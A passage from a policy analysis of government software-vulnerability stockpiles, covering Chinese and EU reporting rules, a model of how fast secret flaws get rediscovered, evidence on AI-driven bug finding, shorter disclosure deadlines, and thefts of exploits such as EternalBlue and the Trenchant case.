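Hacking contests were one of those sources. In 2017 China stopped its researchers from competing abroad, where they had won large prizes for exploits that the organisers then reported to the software's makers. The chief executive of Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, said that year that flaws were "important strategic resources" and "should stay in China". Researchers began to compete at home, most prominently in the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied leaked chat logs from the hacking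 contractor i-SOON, told Insurance Journal that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for a government ministry. According to Lawfare, i-SOON's employees believed that exploits from the contest reached contractors through provincial branches of the security agencies. This is hearsay, but it comes from people whose business was using such exploits.

There is also some evidence that makers are not hearing about flaws that the government knows of. CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations, published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 and only ten in 2022. The ban on publishing before a patch probably explains part of the drop, but if MIIT were telling makers about the flaws, they would release patches and the entries would appear after a delay. The data also fits the account of a single unnamed foreign company that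 reports its own flaws to MIIT. It told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports in return and was hearing of far fewer flaws from China.

### Alibaba and Log4j

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a flaw in Log4j, a free component that records events in a vast number of programs. The flaw let an attacker take over a server by sending it a short line of text. The engineer reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. In December, MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information, because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) cites Reuters and Chinese press reports of the suspension.

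The rules appear to allow what Alibaba did, since it didn't make Log4j and a finder may tell a foreign maker. MIIT may have reasoned that Alibaba had to report within two days because it sold products containing Log4j. Cary and Del Rosso conclude more broadly that companies "seem" to have to report flaws they find in other companies' code as well. Either way, the case probably did more than the modest fines to get Chinese companies to tell MIIT when in doubt.

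The suspension also punished an act that protected Chinese users along with everyone else. *Dragon Tails* warned that the rules could discourage Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to foreign makers. That would be a serious loss because these researchers had been finding a large share of the world's known flaws.

### Flaws that AI finds in China

China's interest in automating the search for flaws is older than today's AI models. In 2017 it started a series of contests for software that finds, exploits and patches flaws by itself. A team from the military's National University of Defense Technology won the first, and two years later the military was managing its own contests, according to *Robot Hacking Games* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The head of Qihoo 360 called the technology an "assassin's mace", a Chinese term for a weapon that lets a weaker side beat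 a stronger one.

No published Chinese rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to deal specifically with flaws found by AI. China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 (CSET has translated the new text), but its 2021 rules on flaws stayed the same. Those rules apply no matter how someone finds a flaw, so a Chinese company whose model finds one in its own product has two days to report it. MIIT should receive more reports as models improve, even if the law doesn't change.

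Some of the flaws reported to China may come from American models. Cary and Del Rosso read the rules as covering any company that does business in China, and they found a handful of foreign companies on the list of those reporting flaws in industrial control systems. If they are right, when Mythos Preview finds a flaw in an American product sold in China, the product's maker must also report it to MIIT within two days. China could then learn of flaws found by a model that Chinese companies are not allowed to use. It isn't clear whether American makers report these flaws.

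China might instead have responded to Mythos Preview by hiding more flaws in its own products. Mosk had to test for this because the study of Project Glasswing used Chinese companies as its main comparison group. If China had told those companies to publish fewer flaws, Glasswing members would have appeared to improve more than they did.

A flaw in a Chinese product can become public in several ways. The maker can publish it in the CVE list, the international catalogue of known flaws, or an outside researcher can do so through an independent organisation without the maker's consent. Some flaws appear only in a Chinese national database. A secret order to hold flaws back would mostly affect Chinese makers, so the share coming from independent organisations should rise. Researchers, who depend on publication for credit and prize money, should also lose interest in Chinese products. Mosk compared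 the six months before the launch of Project Glasswing with the six months from April 2026:

| Monthly average for Chinese products | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that the makers published in the CVE list | 46 | 62 |
| Flaws that independent organisations published there | 99 | 123 |
| Independent organisations' share of all flaws | 63% | 61% |
| Outside researchers who received credit | 50 | 57 |

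None of these changes suggests that China tightened its policy. The share of flaws with high or critical severity barely changed, from 66% to 64%, so makers don't seem to have held back the worst ones while publishing the rest. The typical delay before publication rose from 1.6 to 8.1 days, but it had been 7.9 days in 2024, and Mosk considers this measure weak.

Mosk acknowledges that the test can't detect flaws that never reached any public database. It also measures what China publishes rather than what MIIT collects. If MIIT receives a flaw within two days and the maker publishes it a month later, the flaw looks normal in the CVE list, even if the MSS used it in between.

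### The European Union's 24-hour rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, sets security requirements for almost all hardware and software on the European market. Its reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, as planned. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the reporting platform the same day, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

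A maker must report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack
- general information and an initial assessment within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available

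The maker reports to a national response team, usually the one in the country where the maker has its main European office. ENISA normally receives the report at the same time, and the national team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. Makers must also report severe security incidents that affect their products. The duty applies to organisations that support open-source software from December 2027.

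| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that makers must report | All flaws in their products | Flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| Deadline | Two days | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| First recipients | MIIT | A national response team and ENISA |
| Further recipients | The police ministry and CNCERT/CC | Response teams in other EU countries |

The EU's deadline is shorter, but its law covers far fewer flaws. Anthropic's partners found thousands of flaws, and EU law would require a report on one of them only if someone used it in an attack, while China's rule would cover every one found in a product whose maker is subject to the rule. The EU mostly learns of flaws that at least one attacker already has, so its reports are less useful for building a stockpile.

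### The dispute over a central store

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour deadline. They argued that it would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services could misuse and hackers could steal. They asked the EU to forbid agencies from using the reports for spying or attacks, and to let makers wait until a patch was available. The EU kept the deadline. Shortly before the duty began, *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, repeated the worry about theft and called the resulting registry "an extraordinary target".

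The European Commission addressed the risk of leaks in a supplementary regulation that it adopted in December 2025. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) argues that response teams need the reports to understand the threats in their countries and protect people from them. It accepts that a report could occasionally contain enough for an unskilled attacker to build an exploit. The team that first receives a report may therefore delay forwarding it if the danger outweighs the benefit, restrictions on handling would not be enough, and one of these conditions holds:

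- the maker expects to have a remedy within 72 hours
- the report contains enough information to build an exploit
- a partial report would be enough for the other teams to protect users
- the team is acting as a go-between in a coordinated disclosure that is still under way

It may also withhold reports from a team that hackers have breached or that can't keep them confidential, and it may stop forwarding reports altogether if hackers breach the platform.

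These safeguards make a leak less likely, but they are optional, and a delay in forwarding doesn't keep a report from ENISA. To withhold the report from ENISA, the maker must claim one of a few exceptional circumstances in the 72-hour notification. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit and that the maker has invoked security grounds. The law also limits the damage from a theft by letting the maker wait until there is a remedy before filing its final report, so a thief would often find a description of the problem and not a working exploit.

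The Commission's regulation does much less about misuse by governments. Its grounds for delay all concern leaks, breaches or the needs of an ongoing disclosure, so a team can't withhold a report because the recipient might pass it to an intelligence service. This gap would matter most in a country that, like Britain, has put its cyber defenders inside an intelligence agency.

A report that is useless for an attack can still help an intelligence service. Cary and Del Rosso opposed copying China's system in the United States partly because a shared database of flaws and intrusions would reveal to foreign governments which of their operations defenders had noticed. The European platform collects this kind of information. An intelligence service that could read the reports would learn when a product's maker had discovered one of the service's exploits, and could switch to another before the patch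 arrived.

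## How long a secret flaw stays secret

A government that keeps a software flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it for a while. *Rediscovery* is when someone else, such as the software's maker, a criminal or a rival state, finds the same flaw independently. The more often this happens, the weaker the case for keeping flaws secret.

An intelligence agency could measure its rediscovery rate by comparing the flaws it holds with those that others publish. No agency appears to have released this figure, so outsiders have had to estimate it from other collections of flaws.

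### Two estimates from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined data on 207 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart searched public records to see whether and when anyone else had published the flaw behind each exploit. They estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average after its first discovery. A quarter of the flaws stayed secret for less than about a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the group's flaws. The study concluded that disclosing a flaw might give the public only modest protection, since few other people would have found it anyway.

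Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*, published the same year. They studied more than 4,000 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL library, and counted a flaw as rediscovered when a second person independently reported it. They estimated that 15–20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year.

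Much of the gap between the studies comes from what each one counted. If a foreign intelligence agency had found one of the private group's flaws and told nobody, RAND would have recorded the flaw as undiscovered. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports to the software's maker, including those that arrived while the maker was still writing a patch.

The samples also differed. RAND's came from professionals who had thought each flaw worth turning into an exploit, and such flaws are probably harder to find than the average bug. The other study covered popular products whose makers pay for reports, so many people were searching the same code with similar tools. Its results are a good guide to the risk that someone else will find a flaw in Chrome, but they probably overstate that risk for an obscure industrial controller. RAND's 5.7% is probably too low for a government's holdings,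 because it doesn't count people who find a flaw and keep it secret.

RAND reported that flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years and that 5.7% became public each year. These figures don't fit together if the rate is constant, because an average of 6.9 years would require about 14% to become public each year. RAND calculated the figures by different methods, and some flaws lasted only a short time while others lasted a decade or more, so no single yearly rate describes them all.

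### A simple model of a stockpile

A constant rate still helps show what is at stake. Suppose each flaw known only to a government has the same chance *r* of being rediscovered by someone else each year. After *t* years, the government would still have exclusive knowledge of a share (1 − *r*)^*t* of those flaws. At a rate of 20%, that is 80% after one year, 64% after two and 33% after five.

For a government that starts with 100 flaws and adds none, the model gives these results:

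| Yearly rediscovery rate | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94 | 89 | 75 | 11.8 years |
| 20% (top of the range in *Taking Stock*) | 80 | 64 | 33 | 3.1 years |
| 50% (illustration) | 50 | 25 | 3 | 1 year |

The 50% rate is an unmeasured, hypothetical figure that illustrates what would happen if AI made rediscovery several times more common than it was in 2017.

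At RAND's rate, an agency can stockpile a flaw for an operation several years away. At 50%, it would have to use each flaw soon after finding it, because a flaw saved for a crisis would probably be gone by the time the crisis came.

Even the low rate implies a considerable risk across a collection of flaws. If a government holds 30 flaws and each has a 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year, there is about an 83% chance that somebody will find at least one in that time. Britain's oversight body was right to ask about the combined risk of the flaws GCHQ keeps.

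### When keeping a flaw pays

A government should keep a flaw secret only while the flaw's yearly value exceeds the expected harm, which is the yearly chance of rediscovery multiplied by the damage rediscovery would cause. Suppose the intelligence from one flaw is worth $10 million a year, and an attack by someone else who found it would cost the country $100 million. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 5.7%, the expected harm is $5.7 million, so the government should keep the flaw secret. If the chance is 20%, the expected harm is $20 million, so the government should disclose it. The break-even point is 10%, which lies between the two estimates from 2017.

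Nobody can put reliable dollar figures on most intelligence or most attacks, but the rule still shows what an equities board has to believe when it keeps a flaw. A board that keeps a flaw while thinking an attack would do 20 times as much harm as a year of intelligence from the flaw is worth must also think the chance of rediscovery is below 5%.

The rule should be refined to use only the rate at which attackers rediscover the flaw, because they cause the harm. When the maker finds it, the government loses its access but the public is safer. The decay model should use the rate at which anyone, including the maker, rediscovers the flaw. AI could raise one of these rates much more than the other.

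The model also leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Bunching.** The OpenBSD flaw survived for about 27 years and then fell to a single new model. When a better model appears, a government might lose a large part of its holdings in a few months after years of losing almost nothing. A long record of survival says little about flaws that nobody had searched for with such a tool.
- **Slow patching.** Because many owners install updates late, losing exclusivity is less costly to an attacker than the model implies, and more costly to the public.
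- **Other ways to lose a flaw.** A target can notice an attack, the maker can rewrite the faulty code for unrelated reasons, or a thief can steal the exploit.
- **New flaws.** Programmers keep writing faulty code, and agencies keep searching it.

### What happened to companies with Mythos Preview

The ideal way to learn how AI changes rediscovery would be to compare an agency's secret holdings with the flaws that AI finds. The best public evidence is less direct. In a study of Project Glasswing published in November 2026, the economist Mosk measured what happened when only some software makers could use Claude Mythos Preview.

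The study uses all 176,384 flaws added to the CVE list between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in a Chinese national database. Mosk compared 13 companies that had the model (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms had excluded. The method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other between the six months before the launch and the six months after. This removes any constant difference between the groups, such as Microsoft publishing far more flaws than a router maker.

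A second comparison used 26 large companies outside China, including Oracle, Intel and several banks. Mosk ended this comparison in May 2026 because some of the companies may have received access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. Adding Russian companies to the Chinese group made no difference, as they contributed only ten flaws.

Before the launch, an average Glasswing company published 29 flaws a month. After it, that number rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or 36 extra flaws a month. The same test found no effect for a pretend launch a year earlier, which suggests that the groups were not already diverging. Relative to the 26 non-Chinese companies, the increase was only about 40%, with weaker statistical evidence. That comparison covers only the first two months, before the steepest part of the rise, and those companies could use the best public American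 models. The 120% figure therefore estimates what Mythos Preview added over the tools available to Chinese companies.

High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, and flaws that an attacker can use over the internet without a password roughly doubled. The model also found flaws that require an understanding of what the software is supposed to do, such as missing permission checks. These increased about as much as memory errors, which are the easiest for AI to confirm because they can crash a program.

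The typical time between a company reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. It would have risen if the increase in published flaws had come from companies releasing a backlog of old reports. The flaws that companies credited to their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 a month per company, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, so part of the increase came from people who did not have Mythos Preview.

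Outside researchers also changed where they looked. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch. If the shift is real, secret flaws in software whose makers had no access to the model also became more likely to be found, because displaced experts searched that software instead.

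### What the study says about attackers

Mosk finds that before the launch, attackers were already using about 1.2% of the Glasswing companies' published flaws when those flaws became public. After the launch, that share fell by about 70% relative to Chinese companies and by about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones.

The number of such flaws stayed at about four a month across the Glasswing companies. Mosk's estimates imply that the companies together published about 380 flaws a month before the launch and would have published about 850 with the model's help. Four is about 1% of 380 and about 0.5% of 850, so the larger total explains most of the fall in their share. Mosk also attributes the decline to the larger total and calls it "suggestive rather than established."

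The study shows that finding more flaws didn't lead to a large increase in attacks, but it does not show that AI took zero-days away from attackers. The number of flaws exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month. Public exploit code for the companies' flaws increased by about two thirds over the same period, so attackers had more material to work with but apparently did not use it.

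A government with a stockpile would notice the effect later than the companies did. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the exploits they used between April and September. If Mythos Preview was finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have found in 2027, the number of zero-days should fall that year. There are only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect within half a year.

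The study has other weaknesses:

- Anthropic chose the 13 companies, and they are much larger than most of the Chinese ones.
- Researchers detect attacks on Chinese products slowly. The median delay from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 175 days, compared with none for Glasswing companies. The main comparison therefore rests on very few cases, with eight exploited flaws on the Chinese side and 59 on the other.
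- The counts can rule out a doubling of attacks on Glasswing companies but not a moderate change in either direction.
- The data show when a company published a fix, not when users installed it.

None of this gives a value for *r*, because the public doesn't know which flaws governments hold. As a rough estimate, if the extra flaws are as likely as the old ones to match something in a stockpile, discovery at 2.2 times the old pace would raise RAND's annual rate of 5.7% to about 12.5%. A government that started with 100 flaws in these companies' products would then have about 51 after five years instead of 75. If the annual rate started at 20%, it would have about 6 instead of 33.

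That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Agencies may keep mostly subtle flaws that current models miss, which would make the true rate lower. The true rate could also be higher, because the companies had found far more flaws than they had published. Anthropic's partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 extra publications a month. A flaw that the maker has found and queued is no longer exclusive, even if no public database lists it.

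### Google's figures for 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers all software makers and has no comparison group. The number of flaws published each month in the CVE list rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws published in that period.

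Attacks nevertheless increased. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average of zero-days rose from 8 to 11. Google attributes most of the growth to the rapid use of flaws that were already public, "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig 2026, *Google*).

The figures barely support that reading. If the totals include the zero-days, exploited flaws of all kinds rose from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. Of the seven additional flaws a month, three were zero-days and four were flaws attackers began using after publication. An increase of three zero-days a month is also compatible with Mosk's results, which cover only 13 companies and could not have shown a moderate change.

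Differing definitions complicate the comparison. Google Threat Intelligence Group has defined a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available, even if the maker already knew about it. Mosk counted flaws with evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication. Neither source can count attacks that nobody noticed, and skilled intelligence agencies try to keep theirs unnoticed.

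Google also found that flaws likely discovered by AI were more serious than others. Half of them let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. This may reflect where people use AI more than its abilities, since researchers tend to use it on important infrastructure. The finding still matters for stockpiles, because intelligence agencies want flaws that give them remote control of a machine.

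Attackers do not seem to prefer flaws that AI found. The 1% figure in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026), which comes from the security company VulnCheck, is close to the rate Mosk found for flaws in general. But attackers can exploit individual flaws very quickly. After an AI agent from the company Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups had joined within seven days.

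If a government had been keeping the same BeyondTrust flaw secret, publication would have ended its exclusive access. Six groups would also have begun attacking its citizens' machines before many owners had installed the patch.

### Shorter disclosure deadlines

Companies that look for flaws in other people's software have begun to act as if rediscovery is common. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time software makers get before publication from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for others. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.

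Anthropic's reason is that the old limit assumed people fixed software at human speed and two finders would rarely come across the same bug. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic is well placed to notice a trend, because it reports many flaws and software makers tell it when someone else found one first. But it gives no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether rediscovery has risen from 5% to 10% or from 20% to 60%.

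Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days in widely used products, announced a similar change on the same day. According to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026), the team's disclosure deadline will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

Under the decay model, the deadline for fixing a flaw should depend on the rediscovery rate. If the rate is 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw before a 90-day deadline is about 1.4%, so there is little reason to hurry the software's maker. If the rate is 50% a year, that chance is about 16%, and a 30-day deadline reduces it to about 6%.

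Shorter disclosure deadlines also give governments less time to use their exploits. If Project Zero finds a flaw that the NSA is using, the agency will have about a month before the details come out, instead of the three months it might have had under the old limit. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process can take eight weeks to reach a decision and contact the maker, so a flaw could become public before the board discussed it. China's industry ministry would also lose part of its lead.

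Anthropic has kept some exceptions. It will agree on a different schedule for flaws that makers can't fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products share. The new limits also don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit remains seven days.

Software makers may not finish a patch before a 30-day deadline, and publication would then give attackers a description of a flaw that still works everywhere. A ProPublica investigation, republished by Techdirt in August, reported that Microsoft's use of Mythos Preview had uncovered 90 critical and 141 important bugs in April alone in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within an organisation. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, argues that checking reports, the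 capacity of maintainers and the installation of patches now limit security.

### Replacing what is lost

AI also helps governments find new flaws. An agency that loses half its exploits a year can keep its stockpile the same size if it finds enough replacements.

The stockpile shrinks when an agency loses flaws faster than it finds them. An agency that finds ten flaws a year and loses 10% of its holdings each year will end up with about 100. If the loss rate rises to 50%, finding ten a year sustains only about 20. To hold 100 again, the agency must find 50 a year. That was very hard when each flaw took skilled people weeks of work, but it looks much easier for an agency with a model like Mythos Preview.

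Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped develop, the first such case it had identified. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

An agency might not need a secret flaw if its target is slow to install patches. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that organisations take 243 days on average to install patches, and that Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from known flaws within hours, for well under $20,000. An agency that can turn a new patch into an exploit on the same day might therefore have months to use it against a slow target, such as a neglected office network. The exploit would be of little use against a foreign intelligence service that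 updates its machines at once, and such targets are the main reason for keeping zero-days.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer and professor, expects the supply of exploits to shrink. According to *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026), Green argues that technology companies could use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone writes exploits for them. Police forces that buy hacking tools to get into encrypted phones would then have fewer to choose from.

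How long a flaw stays secret depends largely on who searches for it first and with which model. If Apple has already examined its code with the best model available, an agency that runs the same model on the same code should find little that Apple missed. To find more, the agency would need a better model, far more computing power or some other advantage, such as stolen source code. Products whose makers have no access to the best models are easier targets. The Glasswing restrictions may have given American agencies an advantage, because they helped American companies fix flaws in their software while many Chinese and Russian products went without that help. Foreign governments also use Windows and iPhones, however, which reduces the advantage.

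Replacing rediscovered flaws doesn't undo the harm to the public. In the example above, the agency holds 100 flaws in both cases, but other people rediscover 10 a year in the first case and 50 in the second. If attackers make the same share of those discoveries in both cases, the public faces five times as many attacks in the second through flaws the government knew about.

Cheap replacement also weakens the argument for keeping any particular flaw. The value in the retention rule is what the government would lose by disclosing the flaw. If the agency can find an equally good one for a few thousand dollars, it loses very little by disclosing the first after using it for a short time. AI would then lower the value of keeping a flaw and raise the chance of rediscovery, and both changes favour disclosure. An agency would still have good reason to keep a few flaws that give access to important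 targets and have no substitute, provided it had evidence that others could not find them.

The high rate of rediscovery may also be temporary. Rob Joyce, the former White House official, has compared the effect of AI on old software to a cleansing forest fire. In Healey's version of the idea, AI might eventually find most of the flaws that have built up over decades, and software makers would fix them. The remaining flaws would be hard to find and might stay secret for a long time. Healey expects years of widespread attacks before then, and notes that AI companies cannot protect most industrial equipment, medical devices and home routers.

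### Moving beyond the equities process

In September 2026, Healey and Daniel called for the United States to move beyond the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They argued that the coming "AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities" requires changes to how the government decides which ones to keep for offensive operations. Daniel had defended the process while he was in the White House.

In one month, Microsoft found almost six times as many critical and important bugs in SharePoint alone as the government disclosed through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in all of 2023. If the NSA found flaws at a similar pace, the members of the review board could not estimate the intelligence value and public risk of each one.

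The government could decide most cases by a rule. It would run several widely available models on the affected product and automatically disclose any flaw that at least one of them found. Other people can run the same models, so such a flaw fails the "nobody but us" test. The board would then discuss only the flaws that the models missed, and the government could rerun the search whenever a better model came out.

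A good objection to replacing individual decisions in this way is that a rule based on the flaw alone ignores the target. The missile programme in the earlier gateway example might justify a two-week delay even if every model could find the flaw. The test could also make a flaw seem harder to find than it is. A model may miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next, and an expert with better software to direct the model may succeed where the government's testers failed. The rule should therefore treat finding the flaw as strong evidence for disclosure, but failing to find it as only weak evidence for secrecy.

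Software makers might not welcome the reports either. A government that sent thousands more to overloaded open-source maintainers could delay the most important fixes. It would have to rank the flaws and include patches where it could, as Anthropic does.

Supporters of the present process can also reply that the surge in discovered flaws may not have reached the government. The process covers flaws that agencies find or acquire, and agencies decide how much to search. Nobody outside government knows whether submissions have risen since 2023. Reopening the process to handle more flaws also carries a political risk, because an administration could drop the presumption in favour of disclosure at the same time.

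Congress could settle part of this dispute by asking that the annual report include how many flaws the government was keeping and how many of those other people published during the year. This would give a rediscovery rate for the government's stockpile without identifying any of the flaws in it. If the rate were near RAND's 5.7%, the current yearly reviews might be adequate. If it were near 50%, about half of the flaws that the board chose to keep would be public before their first review.

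## Stockpiled exploits that were stolen or sold

A stockpile also fails when someone steals its contents. Unlike a rival who rediscovers a single flaw, a thief gets finished exploits, often many at once. The government still has its own copies, so it may not notice the theft for years.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It let an attacker take control of a machine over a network without a password or any mistake by the user. Former NSA employees told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had gained a great deal of intelligence with it. They also said officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

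The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they published NSA exploits for firewalls and tried to auction more tools. In January 2017 they offered a set of Windows tools for sale. The NSA warned Microsoft, which postponed its February updates and released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the group published EternalBlue.

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, for taking home a huge amount of secret material, but prosecutors never accused him of supplying the group.

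On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to copy itself between computers. It encrypted each victim's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Within days, Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. Britain's health department put the cost to the National Health Service (NHS) at £92 million, most of it for restoring computer systems. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The $4 billion estimate came from Cyence, a company that models cyber risk.

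NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the American and British governments, Russia's military spread it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It moved through networks using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and a tool that copies passwords from a computer's memory. Wired reported a White House estimate of $10 billion in damage, which Tom Bossert, a former White House security adviser, confirmed. The six companies for which Wired gave separate figures, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, together lost about $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion is estimated damage to victims that Wired did not list.

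### How much of the harm came from keeping the flaw

Microsoft released its patch 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Britain's National Audit Office found that every NHS organisation WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported Windows and could have protected itself with fairly simple steps. These facts make a strong case for blaming the owners of the machines.

But 59 days is much shorter than Healey's average of 243 days to install a patch. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, the patch would have had five years to reach those machines. Microsoft would also have patched Windows XP, which it supported until 2014 and which some hospitals were still using in 2017.

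The security company Symantec found good evidence that EternalBlue made WannaCry spread much further. An almost identical version of WannaCry had been in use since February 2017, but it spread using stolen passwords and reached only a few organisations. The May version used EternalBlue and spread around the world in a day.

Either the NSA or careless owners could have prevented most of WannaCry's damage, so it makes little sense to divide the damage between them. NotPetya is different because it could use stolen passwords to infect fully patched machines on the same network, and the malicious accounting update would have hit Ukrainian companies anyway. Earlier disclosure would probably have reduced the damage outside Ukraine, but nobody can say by how much.

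The NSA's warning prevented harm, because without it the Shadow Brokers would have published the exploit when no Windows user had a patch. The agency can also cite the five years of intelligence it gained, and that the flaw caused no known damage to the public before the theft.

An equities board should therefore count the chance of theft along with the chance of rediscovery. A low yearly probability of theft understates the danger, because one theft can expose an entire collection. A 2% yearly chance of losing 50 exploits together averages out to one lost exploit a year, but software makers can patch one flaw a year much more easily than 50 in a month.

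### The manager who sold to Russia

Governments also depend on the security of the companies that make exploits for them. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, sells exploits to the United States and its closest intelligence allies. It grew out of two Australian companies that L3Harris bought in 2018. Peter Williams, who had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, became its general manager in October 2024. By then he had been selling its products to a Russian broker for two and a half years.

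The charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) cover seven trade secrets stolen between April 2022 and June 2025, and an eighth stolen after that. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes the sales, based on a statement of facts filed with the court. Williams contacted the broker under the name John Taylor and signed a separate contract for each tool. The first contract was worth about $240,000. He was promised $2 million in a December 2023 contract and $500,000 in the last one, in June 2025.

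Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams had legitimate access to that network and used it to copy the code onto a portable hard drive in Washington and Sydney. He then moved the code to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company before sending it on.

In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. The company put Williams in charge of the internal investigation, which concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network. Trenchant dismissed one of his subordinates, and prosecutors say Williams let the man take the blame. Williams recognised that a South Korean broker was using some of the code he had sold, and he later sold at least one more tool. He delivered the last tool while the FBI was investigating.

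Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that he had cost his employer $35 million. That figure began as an estimate Williams gave the FBI, and it covered only two of the eight tools. Zero Day reported that the judge later ordered him to pay the companies $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million in his plea agreement.

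The two sides disagreed about the harm to everyone else. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. The defence replied that they were commercial products rather than classified ones, that the broker also had private customers, and that Williams had picked the tools he thought "least likely to create harm." Outsiders cannot settle this because prosecutors did not name the products that the tools attack. Under the "nobody but us" test, the government clearly should have warned the makers of those products once it knew that a Russian broker had the exploits, but without the names, nobody outside the government can check whether it did.

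On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026), the Treasury alleged that the company had resold the stolen exploits to at least one unauthorised user. The sanctions freeze any property the broker has in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with it, but they can't recover the exploits.

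### Coruna

In March 2026, researchers described an iPhone exploit kit that had passed between several parties. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counted 23 exploits in it, arranged in five complete chains that each let an attacker take control of a phone through a web page. Together, the chains covered every version of iOS from September 2019 to December 2023.

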